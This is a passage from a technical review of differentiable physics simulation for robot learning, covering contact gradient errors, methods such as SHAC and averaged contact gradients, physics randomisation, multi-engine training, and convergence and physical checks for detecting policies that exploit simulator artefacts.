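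$$y^{+} = y - v\,t_c + v\,(h - t_c) = h v - y .$$

The slope is now −1, provided the program also differentiates t_c. The simulated motion hardly changes. In repeated tests on two kinds of simulated robot, the correction greatly improved the optimisation, and a controller trained with it also worked in a simulator without it. The formula divides by the impact speed, so very slow impacts would produce enormous derivatives. Hu and colleagues therefore skip the correction at very low speeds in their code for robots made of springs.

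Soft contact needs a different repair. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a spring-like floor. The gradient oscillated as they varied the starting height, but the oscillations shrank as they reduced the timestep h. With an undamped spring of natural frequency ω, the ball leaves the floor slightly faster or slower depending on when in a timestep it lands, and the effect on its height grows the longer it flies. The gradient can be wrong by up to about hω²t at t seconds after the bounce. With ω = 100 rad/s and h = 2 ms, the error can reach about 20 after one second, compared with a true gradient of −1.

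Very short time steps would fix these gradient errors but take too much computation and memory. Paulus and colleagues instead built DiffMJX, which combines MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, with an integrator that adapts its step size. The integrator computes each step with two methods of different accuracy and retries with a shorter step if the results differ too much. For a bouncing cube, DiffMJX reduced errors in both the motion and the gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. The researchers also had to smooth MJX's collision detection, which switched abruptly between cases such as a cylinder lying flat and one standing at an angle.

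The motion of contact points is a subtler source of error. Beker and colleagues point out that the contact Jacobian gives the velocity of the material at the contact point, which can differ from the velocity of the contact point itself. When a ball rolls at 1 m/s, the material touching the floor is momentarily at rest, while the contact point moves at 1 m/s. The forward simulation needs the material's velocity, but an optimiser choosing where contacts should occur needs the motion of the contact point, which also depends on the curvature of the surfaces.

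### No gradient until something touches

Hu and colleagues simulated a billiards game in which the gradient was exactly zero for most directions of the first shot. In those directions the white ball missed every other ball, so a slight change in direction didn't change the score, and the gradient was correct but useless for improving the shot. A robot that has fallen over can get stuck in the same way if no small change to its controller would get it moving again.

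A more accurate simulator can't help here, so the usual repair replaces the gradient with that of a slightly different world. Paulus and colleagues call theirs contacts from distance. They extend MuJoCo's soft contact beyond the surface, so that bodies a short distance apart already repel each other weakly. If the simulation used these forces directly, a four-legged robot would hover above the floor as if standing on a soft foam mat. They therefore calculate every step twice, with and without the extra forces. The robot moves according to the ordinary forces, F, but the backward pass uses the derivatives of the modified ones, F̃:

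$$\text{motion: } F(x), \qquad \text{gradient: } \frac{\partial \tilde F}{\partial x}(x) .$$

They tested this in planning, where a program repeatedly improves a short sequence of movements by following the gradient. In one task, a simulated person had to hit a ball with a racket attached to one hand and catch it at a target with the other hand, whose arm had 63 muscles. Plans were scored only by the ball's distance from the target. Planning with ordinary gradients failed because the ball was initially going to miss both hands. Planning with contacts from distance succeeded. A planner that tried up to 1,024 random sequences came close but couldn't hold the ball steady at the target. When the task was to swap two balls already lying in a hand, ordinary gradients were enough, because gravity kept the balls in contact with the hand.

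Paulus and colleagues also used the method to estimate the side length of a real cube, which is 100 mm, from the recorded tosses described earlier. With ordinary MJX, estimates that started at 60 or 140 mm stalled or improved very slowly. Adding contacts from distance fixed this, and adaptive integration made the estimate more accurate.

Dojo, the engine with maximal coordinates described earlier, gets a similar effect from its contact solver. The Signorini condition says that the product of the normal force and the gap is zero. An interior-point solver replaces the zero with a small positive number ρ and reduces it in stages:

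$$f_n \times \text{gap} = \rho .$$

With ρ = 0.01 N·m, the floor would push on a foot 1 cm above it with a force of 1 N, and on a foot 1 mm above it with 10 N. The force changes smoothly with the gap, so it has a useful gradient before the foot lands. Dojo solves for the motion at a ρ close to zero, but can take its gradient from an earlier stage with a larger ρ. Shu and colleagues note that this gradient comes from the relaxed equations, not from the step that moved the robot, and so recommend that papers report both values of ρ.

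### Gradients that explode over long runs

The chain rule multiplies the matrices A_t together, one for each simulation step. If each step magnifies a small change by 5%, 32 steps magnify it about fivefold and 400 steps about 300-million-fold. Gradients can grow this much even when every derivative is correct. Walking robots often magnify small changes, since a foot that lands slightly early changes all the motion that follows.

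In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measured the variance of the gradient for a four-legged "ant" in Brax. The variance grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the average reward varied smoothly with the parameters. Shrinking the controller's initial parameters a hundredfold stopped this growth, so the controller was partly responsible.

They then tried to train the ant through 400 steps and found no useful controller despite an extensive search over training settings. Limiting the size of the gradient, a common remedy, didn't help. Cutting the chain into shorter pieces worked only for a narrow range of lengths. When the pieces were too short, the ant typically learned to lunge a little way and stay on its feet. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns from trials, easily beat all of these attempts.

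Short Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), from Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, made cutting the chain practical. It divides a 1,000-step task into windows of, for example, 32 steps. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict the reward that will follow the end of a window. The controller then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t} r_t + \gamma^{n}\,V(x_n) ,$$

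where n is the window's length, V is the critic's prediction and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The gradient passes through the physics inside the window and through the critic at its end. For a humanoid, the gradient over the full 1,000 steps was larger than a million, and the reward jumped about as Xu and colleagues varied a single parameter. With SHAC, it varied smoothly. On a humanoid with more than 150 muscles, SHAC cut training time by a factor of more than 17 compared with the best standard method.

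The critic is also an approximation, and it learns only from simulated runs. If a posture earns more reward in simulation than it should, the critic learns to overestimate its value, and its gradient pushes the controller toward that posture.

Later methods cut the gradient chain in different places. Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic (AHAC) shortens the window when it meets a stiff contact. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) reports a one-line change to SHAC that ignores how the controller's observations depend on its earlier actions. Training still went about as well as before, averaged over five runs, which suggests that SHAC can do without part of the exact gradient.

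### Steps that look flat

Averaging gradients over noise can give a wrong result even when every individual gradient is correct. Suppose a thrown ball earns a reward of 1 if it clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. A slightly harder throw can't change the reward unless the ball only just failed to clear the wall, so every individual gradient is zero and so is g_chain. But the average reward rises with the strength of the throw, because more of the noisy throws clear the wall. This rise can be estimated from the rewards of repeated trials, since some succeed and others fail.

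Replacing the sudden jump with a steep ramp doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, and the average throw is aimed at the ramp. The true slope of the average reward is about 4. Each throw has a 0.4% chance of landing on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. In a batch of 100 throws, the estimate is zero about two times in three, and usually 10 when it isn't. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A batch of identical zeros also has zero measured variance, so a program that chooses the estimate with the lower measured variance would choose the wrong one.

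In an experiment where one block pushed another, the chain-rule estimate worked better with a soft contact spring of stiffness 10, but the trial-based estimate worked better when the stiffness was 1,000. In a tennis-like game, the researchers calculated the time of impact so that the gradient of the ball's bounce had the right sign. The controller trained by the chain rule still missed many balls, because the outcome changes abruptly between hitting and missing the paddle. Training by trial succeeded, as did training with a mixture of the two estimates that relied on trials wherever the two differed greatly.

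It is less clear how much these jumps matter in larger tasks. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, re-examined the earlier examples and found that switching estimates near a jump helped. On robot control tasks, however, they got strong results without looking for jumps, by weighting the estimates by their variance at each step. Suh and colleagues built some of their examples around a cliff or a wall, which may explain part of the difference.

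### Averaging over nearby contacts

In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of averaging only where contact is stiff. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate recordings of people running, jumping, fighting and dancing. Whenever the force on a foot exceeded 400 N, the simulator made ten copies of the robot. It randomly changed the foot's position and velocity in each copy, with standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm/s. All ten copies carried out the same commands for two control steps, and the simulator averaged their states after each step. The gradient passes through all ten copies, so one unlucky landing has less influence on it.

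They used this inside SHAC. Without the averaging, SHAC stalled at a low reward. With it, SHAC reached rewards similar to PPO's with less than a tenth of the simulated experience. They then ran the policies in MuJoCo and measured how far the parts of the body were from the recorded motion:

| Motion | SHAC with averaging | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 34.1 cm | 42.8 cm |
| Jump | 18.6 cm | 18.0 cm |
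| Fight | 13.5 cm | 34.3 cm |
| Dance | 18.5 cm | 19.0 cm |

PPO's slightly better score for jumping is misleading, because its robot kept both feet on the ground. The policies trained with averaging also worked on a real G1 without further training, although the evidence is video rather than measurements.

The averaging affects the motion as well as the gradient, because the simulation continues from the average of the ten copies. If a foot sticks in five copies and slides at 0.2 m/s in the other five, the averaged foot slides at 0.1 m/s, which happened in none of the copies. Its kinetic energy is half the average of the ten copies. The results on the real robot suggest that the policies did not depend much on this.

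### When the gradient is right and the physics is wrong

A gradient can point an optimiser in the wrong direction without giving the controller any false reward. If the gradient has the wrong sign at the bounce, an optimiser set to maximise the ball's final height would raise the starting point, and the simulated ball would end lower. Training would waste time or settle on a poor controller. Exploiting the simulator requires the simulated reward to rise, which an accurate gradient makes more likely.

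One can check for a misleading gradient by moving the parameters slightly along it, rerunning the simulation and comparing the new reward with the prediction. The change has to be large enough, because raising the ball by only 0.1 mm would usually keep it on the same tooth and confirm the false slope of +1. Raising it by 1 cm would reveal the true slope. If the reward rises as predicted, the gradient is sound, and any remaining problem is in the physics.

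Smoothed contact can cause exactly this problem when the robot's simulated motion includes the smoothing. Aditya and colleagues used a contact model that multiplies each contact impulse by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha p}} ,$$

where p is the penetration depth, negative when the bodies are apart, and α sets how sharply contact begins. A foot can therefore push on the floor before reaching it. A policy that earns reward by staying upright could learn to use this support, and an accurate gradient would lead it there.

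They trained policies at three values of α and tested each policy five times in MuJoCo on each of the four motions. The table adds the share of the full impulse that a foot would get 1 cm above the floor, calculated from the formula with p in metres:

| α | Share of impulse 1 cm above the floor | Falls in MuJoCo | Extra penetration in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 20 of 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
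| 100 | 27% | 16 of 20 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 5% | 0 of 20 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

The policies trained with the softest contact clearly depended on it, but this does not prove that they exploited it. A robot that has learned to walk on a floor that gives way by a centimetre could fall on a hard one without having gained from the softness. A more direct test would be to raise α in the same simulator for a policy trained at α = 50 and check whether the reward collapsed. It would also help to record how much of the robot's support came from feet that were not touching the floor.

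Using the smoothing only for the gradient avoids this risk. With contacts from distance, a hand that stops just short of a ball earns no reward, because the ball doesn't move. But the optimiser may then follow a direction that isn't the gradient of any real objective, so, as Shu and colleagues note, the usual guarantees that training will improve the reward no longer apply. Paulus and colleagues handled this by keeping the best plan found during each round of planning rather than the last. Their simulated motion used MuJoCo's ordinary soft contact, which an optimiser could still exploit.

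Training by gradient probably also changes which simulator errors a controller finds. Creep and soft support vary smoothly with the robot's movements, so an optimiser can follow the gradient towards them even from very different movements. Tunnelling through a wall happens suddenly, so random trials can find it by chance, but the gradient doesn't indicate beforehand that a faster swing would get through. A simulator that seems safe after millions of random trials could therefore still have a smooth error that a gradient-based optimiser would find quickly.

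## Varying the physics during training

Nobody knows in advance which of an engine's errors a controller will exploit, so many designers vary the physics during training instead of trying to fix them. In physics randomisation, also called domain or dynamics randomisation, each training episode uses newly sampled values for the physical parameters. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ones: the inertia and shape of bodies, friction and contact settings, motor efficiency, delays and sensor noise.

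Designers usually sample the physical parameters once, at the start of an episode, because changing them partway through can cause new errors. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every step while their centres stayed put, they would lose contact or overlap, and the engine would push overlapping cubes apart.

### When an exploit stops paying

Suppose an ordinary gait earns 100 points at any friction coefficient. An exploit earns 300 if the coefficient is within 1% of 0.8, but otherwise the robot falls and earns nothing. Training at exactly 0.8 selects the exploit. If each episode instead draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.5 to 1.1, the exploit works in 2.7% of episodes and averages 8 points.

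More generally, let p be the share of episodes in which an exploit works, G its gain over ordinary behaviour when it works, and L its loss when it fails. It pays only if

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L .$$

In the example, p would have to exceed one third. The range therefore has to extend well beyond the conditions the exploit needs. The folded leg on a stiff servo, described earlier, becomes unstable at timesteps above 8.2 ms. Drawing the timestep from 8 to 12 ms would leave that instability in 95% of episodes, compared with about 22% for a range of 2 to 10 ms.

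A policy with memory might get around this by working out the friction from its first few steps and using the exploit only where it works. L would then be close to zero, so the exploit would be worth using at almost any p.

### The bias that more samples remove

Let θ stand for the controller's parameters, ξ for one sampled set of physical parameters, and J(θ, ξ) for the average reward under that physics. Training with randomisation aims to maximise the average over all ξ, but it has to estimate this from n sampled simulators:

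$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J(\theta,\xi)\bigr], \qquad \hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i) .$$

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimisation bias as

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Bigr] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The first term is the best score that any controller reaches in its n training simulators, averaged over the possible draws of those simulators. The second is the best average score that any controller could reach over the whole range. The bias can't be negative, because the controller that is best over the whole range was also available in training, and the one chosen there scored at least as well. In fresh simulators, the chosen controller's score usually drops by more than bₙ, because that controller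 is rarely the best over the whole range. The full drop is bₙ plus the optimality gap, which is the chosen controller's shortfall from the best one over the whole range.

Sampling more simulators reduces the bias, because errors that vary between simulators average out. For the 1,000 equally good gaits in the first section, if those errors were independent, using 100 simulators instead of one would reduce the overestimate of the winning gait's speed from 0.16 m/s to 0.016 m/s.

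Muratore and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate controller on some sampled simulators, then retrains copies of it on others. If the copies do much better than the candidate on those other simulators, the algorithm starts again with more simulators.

The researchers tested training on varied physics with two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Controllers trained with a single set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Controllers trained on varied physics mostly succeeded. This is good evidence for better transfer, but weak evidence about contact exploits, because the simulators solved the machines' equations of motion directly, without a general contact engine. The researchers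 also suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failures with the ball, which would be an ordinary mismatch between simulation and hardware.

### From sensor noise to sampled physics

The idea goes back to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural networks to steer the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They simulated its sensors and motors with no noise, with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, or with twice that amount. After five runs at each level, they scored out of ten how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation:

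| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but two of the failures are clear cases of exploitation. In the noiseless simulation, one robot circled the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, and it ran into things because its network was blind on one side.

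The other exploit depended on too much noise. When this robot faced the lamp, neither of its two light sensors received enough light to drive the wheels. The doubled noise occasionally raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forwards. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. A controller can therefore come to depend on the simulator's randomness too.

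Three years later, Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* set out a more deliberate method and used it to evolve walking for an eight-legged robot. Jakobi separated the features that the behaviour should depend on from those that exist only because of how the simulator is implemented. He argued that the features the behaviour depends on should vary enough for the controller to tolerate modelling errors, while the rest should vary so much between trials that no controller can rely on them.

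Jakobi's simulator did not model colliding legs or a dragging belly, because neither happens when a robot walks well. It also let raised legs contribute a little to the robot's speed, which is physically absurd. But the fastest strategy under that rule was to lift every leg that was moving the wrong way, which is also how a real robot should walk. Jakobi had chosen an error that was harmless to exploit, and he reports that the controllers transferred perfectly.

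Later researchers mostly sampled the engine's own parameters. The 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues describes how Peng and colleagues (2018) trained a network with memory to push an object with a robot arm. In the same year, OpenAI also randomised the physics when training a robot hand to turn a cube. For a hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, OpenAI set the parameter ranges automatically, widening each one until the reward dropped by more than a set amount. By 2021, researchers had used randomisation to train controllers that worked on real four-legged robots, drones and two-legged walkers.

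### What every sample has in common

Changing an engine's parameters doesn't change its equations. With separate friction limits for each axis, a foot has 41% too much grip along the diagonal whether the coefficient is 0.3 or 1.1. A gait that uses this extra grip can gain from it in every episode, so p is 1 and randomising the friction creates no incentive to abandon it. The same is true of the creep of loaded contacts in MuJoCo.

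Measuring the simulation optimisation bias doesn't reveal such errors, because the fresh simulators come from the same engine. If all samples shared the errors of the 1,000 gaits, the winner's overstatement would stay at 0.16 m/s even as the measured bias fell to zero. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the sampled simulators cover the real machine, which nobody can guarantee.

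Jakobi's approach would be to vary the artefact itself, for example by rotating the axes of the friction pyramid by a random angle in each episode. A policy without memory could then no longer determine the direction of the diagonal, and the extra grip in any fixed direction would average 12% instead of up to 41%.

Most current training varies only physical parameters such as friction and mass, often within a single engine. Of the 113 methods for robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey, 54 use reinforcement learning in a GPU simulator, and most of those use the same simulator. Policies trained in it can therefore share its structural errors even if every paper randomises those parameters.

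Randomisation can add errors. Reducing a limb's inertia to a quarter of its original value has the same effect on a stiff servo as folding the leg, so a stable joint can become unstable in some samples. A policy could then earn part of its average reward from faults that the original model didn't have.

### The cost of wide ranges

A controller that has to work on every sampled floor may move too carefully on most of them. Stopping from 3 m/s takes 0.57 m at a friction coefficient of 0.8, but 1.5 m at 0.3. A robot that can't tell the two floors apart has to allow for the longer distance on both.

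In *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede saw similar caution in a robot arm that balanced a ball on a plate. EPOpt, which samples physical parameters and concentrates on the worst episodes, produced a controller that coped well when the ball rolled too freely but couldn't solve the task with strong friction. A controller trained against an artificial opponent that pushed on the simulation was more aggressive and had the opposite weakness. Wide parameter ranges alone may not explain EPOpt's caution, because its objective also favours avoiding bad outcomes. A controller trained with neither method was already fairly robust, and all the controllers worked on the real arm.

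Fitting the ranges to measurements from the real robot can reduce this drawback. According to the 2021 review, methods that do so usually perform better in the end than methods with fixed ranges. But if the ranges are narrower, an exploit has to work under fewer conditions.

### Training in several engines at once

Training in more than one engine varies the equations as well as the parameters. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 recorded movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel. Their software translates one description of the robot into each engine's settings and combines the results to update a single policy. They tested the policies in MuJoCo, which they did not use for training. An attempt counted as a failure if the average position error of the body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

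| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Lei and colleagues emphasise the gain of 52.8 percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, but the gain over Isaac Gym alone is only 6.4 points. Policies trained in these two simulators performed very differently in MuJoCo, although both simulators use PhysX. Genesis handles contact much as MuJoCo does, but most policies trained in it failed in MuJoCo. Differences in motor models, settings or software versions may therefore have mattered more than the contact equations.

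In another comparison, on one movement, policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with randomised parameters succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Policies trained in both without randomisation also succeeded in 10%, but adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100%. This suggests that training in a different engine can help policies transfer in a way that randomising parameters doesn't, although the result covers only one movement.

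Training in the engines one after another worked much less well, because the policy tended to forget what it had learned in the earlier ones. A training iteration took 5.0 seconds with the engines in parallel, compared with 4.7 in Genesis alone and 2.1 in Isaac Gym alone. Lei and colleagues report that their policies also worked on a real G1, but they give no measurements, and those policies were also trained with randomised parameters.

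They also prove that a mix of engines can come closer to reality than any single engine, but they assume that some mix describes the real dynamics better than each engine does. A simple case shows what this requires. Suppose that outcomes aren't random, that engine i misses the real outcome in situation s by a distance dᵢ(s), and that training uses that engine for a share wᵢ of episodes. The average miss is

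$$d_{\text{mix}}(s) = \sum_i w_i\,d_i(s) ,$$

which can't be smaller than the best engine's miss in the same situation. The mix can only improve the worst case, and only if the engines fail in different situations. If one engine misplaces a foot by 10 mm in hard landings and another does so in slides, an even mix averages 5 mm in both. If both are 10 mm off in hard landings, so is the mix. This is true even when one puts the foot too far forward and the other too far back, because each episode follows one engine or the other and never anything in between.

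### Blending the engines

In *PaletteSim*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that PolySim's switching between engines can still give the wrong motion if none of the engines captures how a real foot meets the ground. Their simulator, released that November, blends the engines instead. It calculates free motion with ordinary equations, then uses a neural network to correct the positions of points on each body for contacts and joint limits. They trained the network on 251,000 trajectories simulated in MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim.

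The network also receives two numbers, called the engine latent, that set the style of contact. Each engine corresponds to one quarter of the plane of possible values, and values in between give intermediate responses. In one recorded toss of a box, the best prediction from any of the four engines, at any mass tested, missed the landing point by 7.0 mm, while PaletteSim with its latent fitted missed by 0.1 mm. On recordings held back from the fitting, the fitted latent reduced the prediction error score by 20.4% for a walking G1 and 8.1% for tossed boxes, compared with the best latent setting representing a single engine.

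Son and colleagues trained a policy in PaletteSim, drawing a new latent at the start of each episode and randomising the physical parameters as usual. On a real G1, this policy strayed 25.9% less from its commanded path than one trained in MuJoCo Warp with the same reward and parameter ranges. They didn't train a policy with the latent held fixed, so the improvement could come from other features of PaletteSim.

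Blending can correct an error when the engines err in opposite directions, but probably not when they all err in the same direction. Son and colleagues say that all four engines omit the bending of bodies and play in the motors' gears. Acosta and colleagues found some cube tosses hard to reproduce in three different engines, which suggests that engines also share errors in simulating some impacts.

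A neural simulator also has its own errors. In a stability test with 20 ms updates, about 4% of PaletteSim's runs exceeded the preset limits on posture and speed. MuJoCo Warp and PhysX did much worse with integration steps that long, but a policy search could still find the conditions that cause PaletteSim to fail.

### Corrections learned from real contact

Real recordings can supply contact behaviour that no physics engine contains. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) first trained a neural network on simulated movements of a robot hand, including 8,000 with a mustard bottle. The network predicts whether any fingertip will touch the object, then uses that to predict how the object will move. They then trained it further on recordings from a real hand with touch sensors in its fingertips.

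For one object, the network's final predicted position was within 5 cm of the real one in 73.7% of cases, compared with 52.6% for a network trained only on real recordings. For several objects, the figures were 64.7% and 47.1%. The paper calls this task success, but it measures the accuracy of the network's predictions, not a robot's performance. Jing and colleagues note that errors build up over long predictions, and that a yes-or-no contact signal can't represent the direction of slip or the spread of force.

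Such corrections are most reliable near the recorded movements, but training can push a policy far from those movements, as it did with the learned simulators of ANYmal. To correct an exploit this way, researchers would probably have to run the exploiting policy on the real hand, add the recordings to the data and train again.

### Better transfer or fewer exploits

None of these studies counted the exploits that remained after randomisation. Muratore and colleagues measured success on hardware, Lei and colleagues measured success in MuJoCo, and Son and colleagues measured the error in a walking path. A policy can improve on all three measures by coping better with wrong masses and delays, while keeping an exploit that works in every sampled version of the physics. The Khepera experiments come closest to a count, since they identified two behaviours that depended on the wrong amount of noise,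 but they didn't report how common such behaviours were.

One measure in the 2021 review compares the simulated and real-world scores of many policies. A strong correlation suggests that gains in simulation carry over to the real world. If the correlation is weak, the policies may be exploiting the simulator, but ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality can also weaken it.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with a known error, the friction pyramid with separate limits. They could train one set of policies on it with a fixed friction coefficient and another with a randomised one, then switch to a round friction cone and count the policies in each set that lose most of their reward. If the argument about shared structure is right, randomising the coefficient should make little difference to that count.

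## Stricter solver settings, physical checks and tests in a second simulator

Physics randomisation does not remove errors that every sample shares. Designers can reduce some of those errors with stricter solver settings. They can also look for signs that a policy depends on an error by checking each run against basic physics or by running the policy in another simulator.

### What stricter settings cost

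Each of the usual changes can bring a fault of its own:

| Change | Errors it reduces | Cost | New fault it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter timestep | Integration errors, tunnelling, overlap from impacts | Half the step takes twice as many steps | Faster ejection if the engine removes a fixed share of an overlap per step |
| More solver iterations | Missing or uneven contact and joint forces | More time per step; on a GPU, all copies may wait for the slowest | Fuller enforcement of a wrong correction, such as one for a false overlap |
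| Implicit integrator | Energy from stiff servos and dampers | Extra equations to solve in each step | Damping of motion that should persist |
| Stiffer contact | Sinking and false support | None at first, then a shorter timestep | Ejected bodies if the timestep stays the same |
| Continuous collision detection | Tunnelling | Extra distance calculations for fast bodies | False contacts near edges, or lost motion after an impact |

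The timestep affects the most errors. Erez and colleagues explain that engines that step velocities through contact build up an error proportional to the timestep, so halving the error takes twice the computation. Long steps can also make simulations fail. In the stability test by Son and colleagues, only 69.9% of runs with 20 ms steps stayed within the limits in MuJoCo Warp, and 50.2% in PhysX. Shorter steps are often practical because physics can be a small share of training time.

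When a solver stops too early, shortening the step can help as much as adding iterations. Suppose a box rests on another box a tenth as heavy. After ten sweeps of projected Gauss-Seidel starting from zero, the contact forces support 61% of the upper box's weight, and after 20 sweeps they support 85%. Two half-length steps of ten sweeps each also reach 85%, provided the second starts from the first step's final forces. Halving the step also doubles how often the simulator checks for collisions, which takes more time but detects more impacts.

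Neither change corrects the contact equations. In MuJoCo, contacts under load creep even when the solver has fully converged, so users raise impratio or turn on the noslip pass. Frizza used the round friction cone with an impratio of 30 and found that a held cube slipped more slowly but did not stop.

One way to make contacts harder in MuJoCo is to shorten the time constant T, because a resting box sinks into the floor to a depth proportional to T². With a 2 ms step, T can fall from 20 to 4 ms before the virtual spring becomes too fast for the timestep, which reduces the depth 25-fold. Reducing T further requires a shorter step too, and halving both quarters the depth but doubles the computation. If a user instead switches off the engine's safety flag and keeps shortening T without shortening the step, the floor throws bodies out, as described earlier.

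The second way is to raise the impedance. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the box sink a fifth as far without making the spring faster, but it weakens the regulariser that helps the solver converge. For the tall box on two edges described earlier, projected Gauss-Seidel would need 20 sweeps instead of 15 to bring the force error below 1%.

### Replaying the controller at a finer timestep

A designer who trained with loose settings can still test with strict ones. In a convergence test, the designer freezes the trained controller and runs it at the original timestep, half that timestep and a quarter of it. In a separate run, the designer keeps the original timestep but uses many more solver iterations. For 100 episodes that each last 1,000 steps at the original timestep, the runs at all three timesteps take 700,000 steps in total, less than 0.1% of a billion-step training run.

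Unlike Erez and colleagues' self-consistency test, which compared positions over short intervals, this test compares the average return over whole episodes.

If the simulator's error is proportional to h, the return S follows

$$S(h) \approx S_0 + c\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_0 \approx 2\,S(h/4) - S(h/2),$$

where S₀ is the return with no time-stepping error. Suppose the controller scores 100, then 60, then 40. The second fall is half as large as the first, as the formula predicts, and S₀ is about 20. Four fifths of the original return came from the timestep.

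Instabilities, by contrast, disappear once the time step is short enough. The folded leg on a stiff servo, described earlier, is unstable only at time steps above 8.2 ms. A gait that gains from the leg's kicks at 10 ms would lose that gain at 5 ms and lose nothing more at 2.5 ms.

The timestep has to be the only thing that changes, which takes some care:

- The controller should keep its own rate. If it acts every 10 ms, it needs five steps of 2 ms or ten of 1 ms between commands.
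- Delays that the training script counts in steps need twice as many steps when h is halved.
- Baumgarte's factor β should shrink in proportion to h. Otherwise, the same overlap produces twice the exit speed.
- In ODE, keeping a joint's stiffness k and damping b constant means recalculating both of its settings: ERP = hk/(hk + b) and CFM = 1/(hk + b).

A large drop in return is a sign of exploitation, but it can also come from brittleness. A policy trained at one timestep has been trained only on foot contacts as the engine resolves them at that timestep. At a smaller timestep, a foot may land a millisecond earlier or stop slightly higher, and a robot with little margin for balance may fall over even if its policy never gained anything from a simulator error.

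Two further tests help to separate these explanations. One is to make small, harmless changes at the original timestep, such as adding 2% to the robot's mass or pushing it lightly. A brittle policy will probably fail under these changes too. The other is to continue training briefly at the finer timestep. A brittle policy should recover its old return with much the same gait, but an exploiting policy can't, because its behaviour no longer produces the same reward there. Failure to recover is weaker evidence than recovery, since training can stall for other reasons.

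A policy that passes the convergence test may still exploit errors that don't depend on the timestep size, such as the extra grip of a friction pyramid or the filled hollow of a mug.

### Checks while the simulation runs

A simulator can also check the simulated motion as it runs. The energy balance described earlier can catch stepping, contact and joint errors, since all three can add energy. It misses errors that redirect motion or remove energy, so designers need other measurements too.

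Joint error is simple to measure. In maximal coordinates, it is the gap or misalignment between the two sides of a joint. In reduced coordinates, the useful quantity is how far each joint has moved past its limit.

For an engine with rigid contact, a solver residual can measure how badly contact i violates the Signorini condition:

$$r_i = \left|\min\!\left(h\,G_{ii}\,f_{n,i},\;\; \frac{d_i}{h} + v_{n,i}^{+}\right)\right| .$$

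The first term in the residual is the change of speed that the contact force produces, and the second is the gap at the end of the step divided by the time step h. In an exact solution, neither term is negative and at least one is zero, so the residual is zero. If a foot with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 490 N while it is 1 mm above the floor, and h is 2 ms, the residual is about 0.2 m/s. MuJoCo's soft contact violates this condition by design, so its users need the engine's own comparison of forward and inverse dynamics instead.

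Force limits catch violent corrections, but the force measured in a single step depends on the timestep. If a rigid floor stops a 50 kg robot from 1 m/s within one step, the force is 25,000 N at 2 ms and 50,000 N at 1 ms. Averaged over a fixed 10 ms, it is 5,000 N in both cases. A force limit can also be part of the task. *FORGE* (2024) trains assembly policies that take a maximum contact force as an input, which engineers can adjust after each trial. The limit is meant to make assembly gentle, but a policy that respects it also has less opportunity to exploit very large contact forces.

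Penetration depth needs the most care because it depends on which shapes one measures. Abuelsamen describes how the grasping method D-Grasp reported no penetration inside the simulator, which used simplified meshes. Its researchers then compared a single frame with the original meshes, outside the simulator, to get a more meaningful figure. A strict threshold can also reject realistic grasps. Abuelsamen suggests reporting the share of frames with more than 2 mm of overlap, but recorded human grasps in one dataset average 3.25 mm by the same kind of measurement.

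Unless the depth of overlap between objects is measured, a success rate can include successes that no real robot could achieve. D-Grasp reports that a grasp with deep overlap could score better because the object became tangled in the hand's mesh and couldn't fall. Abuelsamen examined the 94% success rate often quoted for a handover method by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues, which includes episodes where the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

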